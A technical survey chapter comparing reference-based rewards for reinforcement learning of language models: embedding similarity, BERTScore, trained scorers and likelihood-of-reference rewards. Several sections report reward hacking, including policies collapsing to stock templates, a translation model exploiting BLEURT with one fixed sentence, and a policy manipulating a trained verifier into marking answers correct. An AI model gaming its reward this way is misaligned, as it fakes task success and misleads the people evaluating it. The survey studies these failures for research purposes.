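Raw cosine similarity is a weak reward because nearly all answers on the right topic score high. GRPO amplifies small gaps between scores, so minor differences in style could determine which answers it reinforces.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, dealt with this by subtracting each answer's similarity to an average text from their dataset:

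reward = 4 × [cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average text)]

Suppose one answer has a similarity of 0.90 to the reference and 0.80 to the average text, and another has 0.88 and 0.70. The first has the higher raw cosine similarity, but the adjusted rewards are 0.40 and 0.72, so the second wins. The correction works because it subtracts more from generic answers. The factor of 4 matters only because it sets this reward's weight relative to the others the researchers added to it, which were for a correct final answer, the right format and visible reasoning.

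Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, using human tutors' explanations as references. Language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the results gave each version of the model an Elo rating, as in chess. The version trained with embedding similarity as the reward reached 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE-L, 1481 for a reward from a prompted language model and 1467 for the starting model. A 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE-L to the embedding reward lowered the rating by 12 points. On a separate set of reasoning questions, all three rewards led to about 58% accuracy, so the choice of reward affected the explanations more than the answers. The study didn't include a reward model trained on preferences.

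Another option is a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward when the similarity s is below τ, and a reward of (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. This gives all poor answers below the threshold the same reward. Above the threshold, the reward is a linear rescaling of s, so if every answer in a GRPO group passes, the advantages are the same as with raw cosine similarity.

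### RefAlign and trained reward models

The most extensive comparison with preference-based training is in *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called RefAlign. The researchers first tested BERTScore as a way to choose among answers. For each of 600 prompts, a language model wrote three answers, and the researchers added a rejected or meaningless one. BERTScore recall and a 7-billion-parameter reward model each chose the best of the four, and GPT-4o compared their choices.

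Against the reward model, BERTScore won or tied in 73% of cases with answers from Zephyr-7B and 74% with answers from Mistral-7B. The reward model won or tied in 76% and 80%. About half of all cases were ties, which include those where both scorers chose the same answer. Excluding ties, BERTScore won 47% and 43% of the time, so it was slightly worse than the reward model. METEOR, an older word-matching score, won only 28% and 31%.

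RefAlign trains a model by sampling two answers to each prompt and making the one with the higher reward more likely. The reward is BERTScore recall multiplied by 1 + 1/(C + length), where C is 40 in the main preference experiments. The factor is meant to discourage long answers, but it falls only from 1.007 for an answer of 100 tokens to 1.002 for one of 400. An increase in recall from 0.600 to 0.603 offsets this quadrupling of length.

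The preference experiments used reference answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the policies. The main alternatives were DPO and SimPO, which train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, labelled here by a trained preference model called PairRM. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The adjusted rates correct for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

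| Training | Mistral-7B, adjusted | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, adjusted | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| SFT on the references | 21.0 | 20.9 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 26.8 | 24.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 32.1 | 34.8 | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| RefAlign | 31.5 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 47.0 |
| SimPO, BERTScore labels | 35.9 | 40.7 | 39.3 | 47.0 |

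On Llama, RefAlign beats SimPO by 6.5 points on the raw rate but loses by 5.8 after the adjustment for length, so its raw lead comes from longer answers. RefAlign's answers grew by 23% on Llama and 57% on Mistral. The two SimPO rows are the closest to a direct test of the scorers, because Zhao and colleagues kept SimPO's original settings and used BERTScore to choose the better answer. On the adjusted rate, BERTScore labels were 3.8 points better on Mistral and 5.4 worse on Llama. This comparison is still confounded, because only the BERTScore runs had references from a 70-billion-parameter model.

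RefAlign also beat SFT on the same references by 10.5 and 6.4 adjusted points, whereas SFT had matched or beaten BLEU in most of Chang and colleagues' experiments. On MT-Bench, however, SFT scored 6.9 on Mistral and RefAlign scored 6.6.

### Safety and stated confidence

For safety training, RefAlign used one helpful and one harmless reference per prompt and added the two similarity rewards, weighting the harmless one four times as heavily. GPT-4o compared RefAlign's answers to 83 inappropriate questions with those of Beaver-v3.0, a model that had gone through three rounds of reinforcement learning with separate trained models for helpfulness and harm. It judged RefAlign's answer less harmful in 48% of cases and more harmful in 29%, and more helpful in 49% and less helpful in 35%.

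These results are fragile. With four sampled answers per prompt instead of two, RefAlign won 43% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 45%. With references taken from the original safety dataset instead of Llama, it won only 14%. That dataset contains some bad references, including one that gives a user an invented bank balance. On about 3,000 prompts, a harm-scoring model trained by Beaver's developers rated RefAlign slightly more harmful than Beaver, though far less harmful than the starting model. The scoring model may favour Beaver because both came from the same project.

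The third task was to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. For two answers to the same question, the additional reward is the difference in stated confidence multiplied by the difference in similarity to the reference, so it is positive when the answer closer to the reference also has the higher confidence. For Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.633 to 0.018. CONQORD, which uses a trained reward model, reached 0.186. Across four models and two question sets, RefAlign had lower calibration error than CONQORD in six of eight comparisons and higher accuracy in all eight. The two exceptions on calibration were both for Mistral, where RefAlign's errors were 0.145 and 0.254 and CONQORD's were 0.023 and 0.028. A low calibration error doesn't show that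 a model's confidence is lower on its wrong answers, since a model could get a low error by stating its average accuracy every time.

### Imitating a teacher with PGSRM

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) tested a simpler version with much smaller policies. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reference answer and the policy's output, with negative values set to zero. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, learned to name the result of mixing two colours, give antonyms and sort words into categories. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million, learned to copy text exactly and to rewrite positive sentences as negative ones.

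The similarity reward was compared only with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. That binary reward stayed near zero on all five tasks over 100,000 training episodes, because these small models almost never produced a correct output by chance. The similarity reward rose on all five, reaching 0.7 to 0.8 for antonyms and 0.35 to 0.5 for categories. An embedding gives partial credit for a near miss, so the policy can learn from incorrect outputs.

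The study tracked the training reward and measures of training stability, not accuracy or human ratings, so its results are evidence that the reward can be optimised, but not that the tasks were learned well. On exact copying, the reward levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect copy would score 1, so many outputs must have contained errors. On sentiment inversion, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the policy's outputs became almost deterministic. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated responses could get high similarity scores without doing the task.

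### Predicting human preferences

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a strong commercial embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with several trained scorers in a test of pairwise agreement. One of these scorers is the paper's own model, POLAR, which scores an answer by comparing it with a reference. POLAR was first trained to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model, then fine-tuned on 150,000 prompts for which people had ranked three answers. In the test, the best answer to each question served as the reference, and the scorer had to prefer the second-best answer to the third. The embedding model scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the reference, while the two conventional reward models scored answers without a reference.

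| Task (% correct) | Embedding similarity | POLAR, 1.8B | InternLM2-Reward, 20B | Skywork-Reward, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66.1 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
| Language-processing tasks | 62.8 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Multilingual | 64.0 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
| Chat | 71.1 | 75.1 | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| Brainstorming | 61.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Role playing | 70.6 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
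| Science and technology | 72.9 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| Instruction following | 50.0 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| Question answering | 57.1 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| Creative writing | 78.1 | 85.5 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| Coding | 47.1 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 60.5 |
| Reasoning | 77.8 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Average | 65.5 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 72.4 |

Embedding similarity scores 8.5 points below POLAR on average and is no better than guessing on coding and instruction following. But it comes within 1.2 points of the 20-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on more than 2.4 million preference pairs, and it beats both conventional reward models by wide margins on science and creative writing. Its lead on reasoning means little, because the embedding model may have been tested on slightly different questions. The other scorers' reasoning results are all possible scores on a set of 13 questions, but its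 77.8% is not.

Most of POLAR's advantage seems to come from fine-tuning on human rankings. Before that step, it averaged 66.3%, almost the same as the embedding model, even though it had already been pre-trained on nearly a trillion tokens.

One of the paper's examples shows what a trained scorer can add. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." The larger version of POLAR gave −1.3 to a correct answer in different words and −9.5 to a copy of the reference with 3 changed to 2. A correct answer that spelled out the word first got only −6.5. Dou and colleagues didn't train a policy with embedding similarity, so their test doesn't show how well it would have worked as a reward.

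### BERTScore and a small trained scorer

Li and colleagues, whose ROUGE-L results appear in the previous chapter, trained policies with BERTScore and compared it with PrefBERT, a scorer they built from a 150-million-parameter network. PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5. They trained it on 19,000 rated examples, so it is a small reward model rather than a training-free proxy.

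| Reward in training | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B policy | GPT-4 rating, 3B policy | Human rating, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

BERTScore was no better than ROUGE-L overall. As the larger policy trained, the BERTScore reward rose by about 0.25, but GPT-4's rating of the answers fell slightly and the human rating hardly changed. The smaller policy got much worse. On questions from a Reddit forum, the share of its answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 49% to under 1%.

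Poor references are a likely cause. SFT on the same references gave the smaller policy a rating of 2.57, close to the 2.47 it got with BERTScore as the reward, so the similarity reward may have made the policy's answers resemble bad ones. RefAlign's gains came with references from a much stronger model. PrefBERT used the same poor references and still improved both policies, probably because it was trained on quality ratings and didn't reward similarity alone.

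Li and colleagues report an overall human rating of 3.36 for PrefBERT, which can't be right because their averages for the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. Human raters gave at least 4 to 51% of the answers for PrefBERT, 41% for BERTScore and 38% for the untrained model.

### Negation, changed facts and wrong numbers

A reference-based reward should rank a correct paraphrase above a false near-copy, but embeddings often do the opposite. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which the negation of a reference answer was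 nearly as similar to that answer as the model's actual conclusion was.

Embedding models miss some changes in meaning more often than others. *Sentence Smith* (2025) edits sentences automatically to change their meaning. Embedding models failed on 29% of the edits that added negation and about 9% of those that replaced a word with a more general one.

Much of this apparent blindness to negation comes from word overlap. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared reversed statements with faithful restatements across nine embedding set-ups. The reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and the restatements about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal was closer to the original than the restatement was. After controlling for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement did in 29 of 36 cases. Negation therefore does change the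 embedding, but differences in wording can change it more.

That helps little when similarity is used as a reward, because a policy's answers aren't matched for overlap. A wrong answer that uses the reference's wording can score higher than a correct answer worded differently. The same error occurred with BLEU in the Canberra and Sydney example.

Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Embedding models built from large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. With four-digit whole numbers, average accuracy was exactly 50%. This test is harder than comparing an answer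 with a reference that already contains the right number, because the model has to work out which number satisfies the condition. But the results suggest that a wrong figure in a long financial or medical answer would reduce the policy's reward only slightly.

### Raising similarity without improving

Few published training runs show a policy gaming embedding similarity, and most of those involve BERTScore or a related token-level score. Besides Li and colleagues' runs, the clearest case is *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), which rewarded a model for writing sentences whose token embeddings resembled those in a collection of texts. The trained model kept reusing a few templates. Direct speech appeared in 95% of its sentences, compared with 40% of the original texts. With a word-overlap reward, the figure was 99%.

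Rewarding low similarity is even easier to exploit. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) tried to stop a model from reproducing its training data by rewarding text that differed from it. The model learned to produce blank space or repeat the same words.

The score is sometimes a poor guide for choosing training data. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained models to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal representation of it. Choosing training pairs by BERTScore barely changed BERTScore and slightly lowered two measures of how much information the reconstruction preserved. Choosing pairs with a language-model judge improved both measures but lowered BERTScore.

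BERTScore has resisted one kind of attack better than a trained metric. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to maximise several automatic scores, including BLEURT, a neural metric trained on ratings of translations. The English-to-German model found a sentence praising a hotel's location and staff that BLEURT scored at about 0.87 even when the reference was "123". That sentence and a near-identical variant made up 36% of its translations of the test set, and the model's BLEU score fell to zero. Training on BERTScore caused no such collapse, probably because each token has to match something in the reference and no fixed sentence can match every reference. However, BERTScore rose by only 0.7% before training stopped helping, so the model had hardly changed.

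Whole-text cosine has no comparable test. Pappone and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps and say that a policy could still game their reward in unforeseen ways.

### Agreement between embedding models

If embedding models made different mistakes, a team could train with one and check the results with another. The evidence on this is indirect. Yan and colleagues found that translation metrics built on the same pretrained network rose and fell together more closely than others. BERTScore and BLEURT, both based on BERT, tracked each other especially closely, even though one resisted gaming and the other collapsed. A second metric from the same family is therefore a poor independent check.

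Zhao and colleagues repeated their 600-prompt comparison using five different networks to compute BERTScore. Four of them won or tied against the reward model in 70% to 74% of cases. The fifth, BART-large, had the lowest rate on Zephyr's answers, 64%, and the highest on Mistral's, 79%. A network that works well for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another. The study doesn't report how often the networks chose the same answers, and similar success rates don't show that they did.

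### Giving similarity a smaller role

Several recent methods use similarity only where its errors can do limited harm. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines cosine similarity with two checks for errors that similarity can miss. One uses a separate model to test whether the answer and reference imply or contradict each other, and the other compares the names and other entities they mention. The policy gets +1 if the weighted total passes a threshold and −1 otherwise.

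*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le et al., 2025) uses similarity to give partial credit on math problems that a model solves by writing code. An attempt with a correct final answer gets a reward of 1, and a failed attempt gets up to 0.5, depending on how closely its code resembles that of successful attempts at the same problem. If no attempt succeeds, none gets partial credit. The full method, which also changes how rewards are spread over the steps of a solution, averaged 51.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for GRPO.

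In longer tasks, a model can accumulate reward for similarity by repeating steps that match the reference. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a successful one, and gives credit only when the match is further along in the successful attempt than any match already rewarded. Each step of the successful attempt can earn credit only once, so repeating a matching step earns nothing more.

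## The likelihood of a known answer

Word overlap and embedding similarity compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. A likelihood reward instead measures how probable the reference answer is, given the reasoning the policy has written out. On questions with short, definite answers, policies trained this way have done about as well as policies trained with an automatic checker or a trained verifier. On long answers, the policy learns almost nothing from the plain probability, and training with the other versions of the reward has mostly worked no better than SFT.

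Suppose the correct answer to a word problem is 6. Once the policy has written its reasoning, a program puts "6" where the policy's own answer would go, and the policy computes the probability of "6" at that point. The probability might be 0.95 if the reasoning arrived at 6 and 0.01 if it arrived at 7. An embedding model would represent 6 and 7 almost identically. Computing the probability takes one pass over the text because the policy doesn't have to generate anything more. In *NOVER* (2025), this took only about 5% of training time.

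### Rewards built from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to a text one token at a time. Let p(t) be the probability of the reference answer's t-th token, given the prompt, the policy's reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens, and let T be the number of tokens in the reference. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared four simple rewards. The last two columns of the table show their values for a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 or 0.05.

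| Reward | Formula | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1) × … × p(T) | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Average probability | [p(1) + … + p(T)] / T | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log p(1) + … + log p(T) | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | [log p(1) + … + log p(T)] / T | −1.69 | −1.15 |

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriFree, a method that uses the plain probability of the reference answer as the reward. On average, this equals the reward from letting the policy answer and scoring it 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If some reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, a checker gives it a reward of 1 in 30% of tries and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues proved that this makes the training updates less noisy.

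*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average probability. The example in the table, taken from that paper, shows how one unexpected token, perhaps a synonym, can multiply the plain probability by five while barely changing the average. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it, and only the floor at zero can affect the advantages.

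JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, averages the reference's probability over a group of G attempts and then takes the logarithm:

group reward = log[(P(1) + … + P(G)) / G]

P(i) is the plain probability of the reference answer after attempt i. An attempt's advantage is the group reward minus the group reward recomputed without that attempt. If four attempts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first three each have an advantage of −0.20 and the fourth has an advantage of 1.10.

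*NOVER* starts from perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The method adjusts perplexity for the length of the reasoning and then keeps only each attempt's rank within its group, so the size of the gaps between attempts doesn't matter.

### Two ways to raise the reward

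Because the policy's own weights compute the score, training can raise it by making good reasoning more likely or by making the reference more likely after any reasoning. For the log-probability reward, the update is the sum of two terms:

log P(reference | reasoning) × ∇ log P(reasoning) + ∇ log P(reference | reasoning)

∇ stands for the change in the weights that most increases the quantity after it. The left term is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the right term is SFT on the reference answer, with the policy's reasoning placed before the answer.

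The SFT term applies even when the reasoning is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with 7 apples when the answer is 6. The log-probability update still trains the policy to write "6" afterward, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the SFT term by the probability of the reference answer, so the term has little effect after bad reasoning. RLPR and NOVER leave out the SFT term.

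### Long answers and rescaling

Plain probability is not a useful reward for long references. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.80 after one attempt and 0.82 after another. The probabilities of the whole reference are about 4 in 10^20 and 6 in 10^18, so both rewards are practically zero. The log-probabilities, −44.6 and −39.7, still differ clearly.

How much this matters depends on how the training method turns rewards into advantages. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts in the group but don't divide by the spread. The advantages from plain probability are then around 10^−18, and the policy doesn't change. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would turn any two unequal rewards into −1 and 1. But rescaling doesn't make the two rewards equivalent, as a group of four attempts shows:

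| Probability of each token | Advantage from probability | Advantage from log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.65 | −1.35 |
| 0.81 | −0.63 | −0.44 |
| 0.82 | −0.44 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

With plain probability, only the best attempt gets a positive advantage, and the other three get nearly equal negative ones. Even this holds only if the advantages are computed exactly. GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and with numbers this small, that constant would shrink all four advantages to nearly zero. VeriFree's SFT term would also stay near zero, because it uses the unscaled probability.

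Rescaling also removes the difference between log-probability and average log-probability in the reinforcement term, because dividing every reward in a group by the reference length T doesn't change the rescaled advantages. Without rescaling, the log-probability reward gives more weight to prompts with long references. Rescaling doesn't remove the difference for JEPO, which averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues rescale their advantages and still found that JEPO worked poorly on proofs when they divided the log-probabilities by length.

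### Short answers in mathematics

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They sampled 32 attempts per problem and ran each method twice. The binary reward was given only when an answer exactly matched the reference. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems each policy answered correctly with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token.

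| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

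According to the paper's text, every likelihood reward beat the binary reward, but the two log-probability versions scored slightly below it for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 2.4 points. With only four attempts per problem, log-probability scored below the binary reward in three of the four columns. The safest reading is that the methods are about equally good. SFT did badly because the researchers removed the worked solutions and trained the model to answer immediately, so the result doesn't show how SFT on good reasoning would compare.

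When the policies sampled their answers at random according to their probabilities, those trained with the log-probability reward scored 7 to 13 points below those trained with the binary reward, a weakness that doesn't show up under greedy decoding. On MATH, Qwen scored 44.2 with the log-probability reward and 55.4 with the binary reward.

Suppose a policy can't tell which of two answers is right, and the first is right 60% of the time. If it puts 99% of its probability on the first answer, sampling gives the right answer about 60% of the time, but its average log-probability is −1.85 because the right answer gets only 1% probability in the other 40% of cases. If it splits its probability 60–40, its average log-probability improves to −0.67, but sampling gives the right answer only 52% of the time. Greedy decoding gives 60% in both cases. The log-probability reward therefore favours probabilities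 that match how often each answer is right. The trained models are consistent with this. On MATH, Llama's perplexity on the correct answers was 2.2 when trained with the log-probability reward and 13.9 with the binary reward.

### Comparisons with trained verifiers

These mathematics experiments used an exact-match check, which needs no training and very little compute. A trained verifier, a network that judges whether an answer means the same as the reference, is a fairer comparison for testing substitution. The standard verifier in this work has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on judgements by Google's Gemini 2.0, so it closely resembles a reward model, although it didn't learn from human preferences.

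Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with VeriFree and with this verifier on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The two benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of university-level knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: start | Verifier | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: start | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
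| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched the verifier throughout, but every training answer had fewer than seven tokens, and plain probability works best on answers that short. The method also counts "1.6" as wrong when the reference is "8/5". When Zhou and colleagues let it count several equivalent forms as correct, accuracy on mathematics improved slightly.

Yu and colleagues didn't limit the length of the references. Their model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for one trained with the verifier, 52.6 for a rule-based checker and 49.4 for their own reproduction of VeriFree. When they replaced token averaging with the likelihood of the whole reference, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

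They also tested the scorers directly on 100 prompts, each with eight answers that people had marked right or wrong. On general questions, the verifier scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Average probability did at least 20% better, and it beat the verifier even when a half-billion-parameter model computed it. This is strong evidence for the signal, but the sample is small.

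*NOVER* reports a wider margin in favour of likelihood. On free-form WebInstruct questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.6% with NOVER's rank-based reward, 33.5% with SFT and 30.0% with the trained verifier. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier by writing the opening steps and prompting it to finish the calculation, and the verifier sometimes solved the problem and then marked the answer correct.

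SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning on FANToM, a set of questions about what people in a conversation know, by 29.7% to 23.4%. Some of the questions rest on false premises, and the right response is to decline to answer. The starting model hardly ever declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no correct refusals to reward, whereas SFT could train the model to copy them.

### Proofs and open-ended instructions

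To test long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. The table gives perplexity on held-out reference answers, where lower is better. The numbers in brackets are average reasoning lengths in tokens. An empty reasoning section counts as five tokens because of its formatting.

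| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
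| Average log-probability | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

Policies rewarded with plain probability learned nothing about proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. The table omits the binary reward because a policy would almost never reproduce a whole proof word for word. The log-probability reward matched SFT almost exactly. The lengths in brackets show that the policies had stopped reasoning, and without reasoning the log-probability update is the same as the SFT update.

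Perplexity is also a weak gold reward here, because it is nearly the same quantity that training on the log-probability reward optimises. Nobody judged whether the trained policies wrote better proofs or more helpful responses, so the experiment can't show whether the log-probability reward could replace a reward model for open-ended writing.

### Why the reasoning disappears

On the mathematics problems, the log-probability rewards shortened the reasoning early in training, but its length later recovered. Qwen's reasoning on MATH started at 222 tokens and ended at 381. On long answers, the reasoning also shortened, but its length did not recover.

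Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the starting models. They generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems from each dataset. Within a problem, the reference tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning. When the proof problems were pooled, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive, but that doesn't affect training, which only compares attempts at the same problem. The starting model also predicted the reference better straight after the question than after its own reasoning.

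The logarithm may add to the pressure. If half of a policy's reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 and the average log-probability is −1.20. A policy that ignored its reasoning and always gave the reference a probability of 0.5 would be right just as often, but its average log-probability would be higher, at −0.69. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, proves that the average log-probability can't exceed the logarithm of the average probability, and that the two are equal when the prediction doesn't depend on the reasoning. The logarithm can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also collapsed with the average-probability reward, which doesn't use one.

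Attempts to preserve the reasoning worked but didn't improve the results. A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning longer, as did a penalty for each token below a minimum length, but both made the reference answers less probable. A warm start first trained the model to predict reference answers that followed its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT. The paper suggests that a model writing a long answer may do the necessary reasoning internally as it goes, which would make a separate reasoning section unnecessary.

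Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO, which eventually beat SFT on held-out proofs with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, used larger batches, and also measured only likelihood. When they removed the SFT term, the model improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse likelihood. Much of the improvement clearly came from that term, so plain SFT is a sensible first choice for a team with long references.

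### Credit for individual tokens

A likelihood reward gives one score to a whole piece of reasoning, including its useless steps. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, try to divide the credit more finely. They start with the log-probability reward and GRPO. They then compare how probable each reasoning token is when the prompt includes the correct answer with how probable it was for the starting model, which hadn't seen the answer. Tokens that become more probable get extra credit:

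token's advantage = A + λ × |A| × w

Here A is the advantage of the whole attempt, w is the token's relative credit on a scale from −1 to 1, and λ is 0.1 in the best-performing version. If an attempt has an advantage of 1, its tokens therefore have advantages between 0.9 and 1.1, and the adjustment cannot turn a reward into a penalty.

| Training | Average of 7 maths and science tests | Average of 4 general tests |
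|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Binary reward | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Log-probability with token credit | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-probability reward alone matched the binary reward on mathematics and science and beat it on all four general tests. The further gain from token credit is less certain. More than half of the improvement in the mathematics and science average comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 questions, on which accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Without limits on the token-credit adjustment, the general average fell to 34.3 and the policy's KL divergence swung sharply during training, even though fewer than 5% of tokens had needed limits.

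### What the policy can and cannot game

A policy can't raise this reward by padding its answer, copying key terms into it or finding a stock sentence that the scorer rates highly, because the answer being scored is always the reference. These tricks do work against other reference-based rewards.

The policy's weights compute the score, however, so in principle the scoring could become more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this danger for models that judge their own answers, which can learn to output "yes" for almost everything and so raise their reward without improving their answers. A likelihood reward is harder to inflate because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making one answer more probable makes others less so. Rewards for the likelihood of the model's own output don't have this protection, since the policy can raise them by becoming more confident in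 any answer.

The policy can still memorise the training answers and give them a high probability regardless of the reasoning it has written. The SFT term encourages this. Tang and colleagues found that a small weight on the term worked best on MATH, and they suspect that larger weights led to memorisation. Yu and colleagues' subtraction should help if the current policy computes both scores, because a memorised answer is also probable without reasoning. Checking the reward on held-out prompts would expose memorisation.

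Reasoning can also raise the score by revealing the answer instead of working it out. Piao and Park acknowledge that their token credit may favour "answer-revealing cues", because a token that states the answer becomes much more probable when the prompt already contains the answer.

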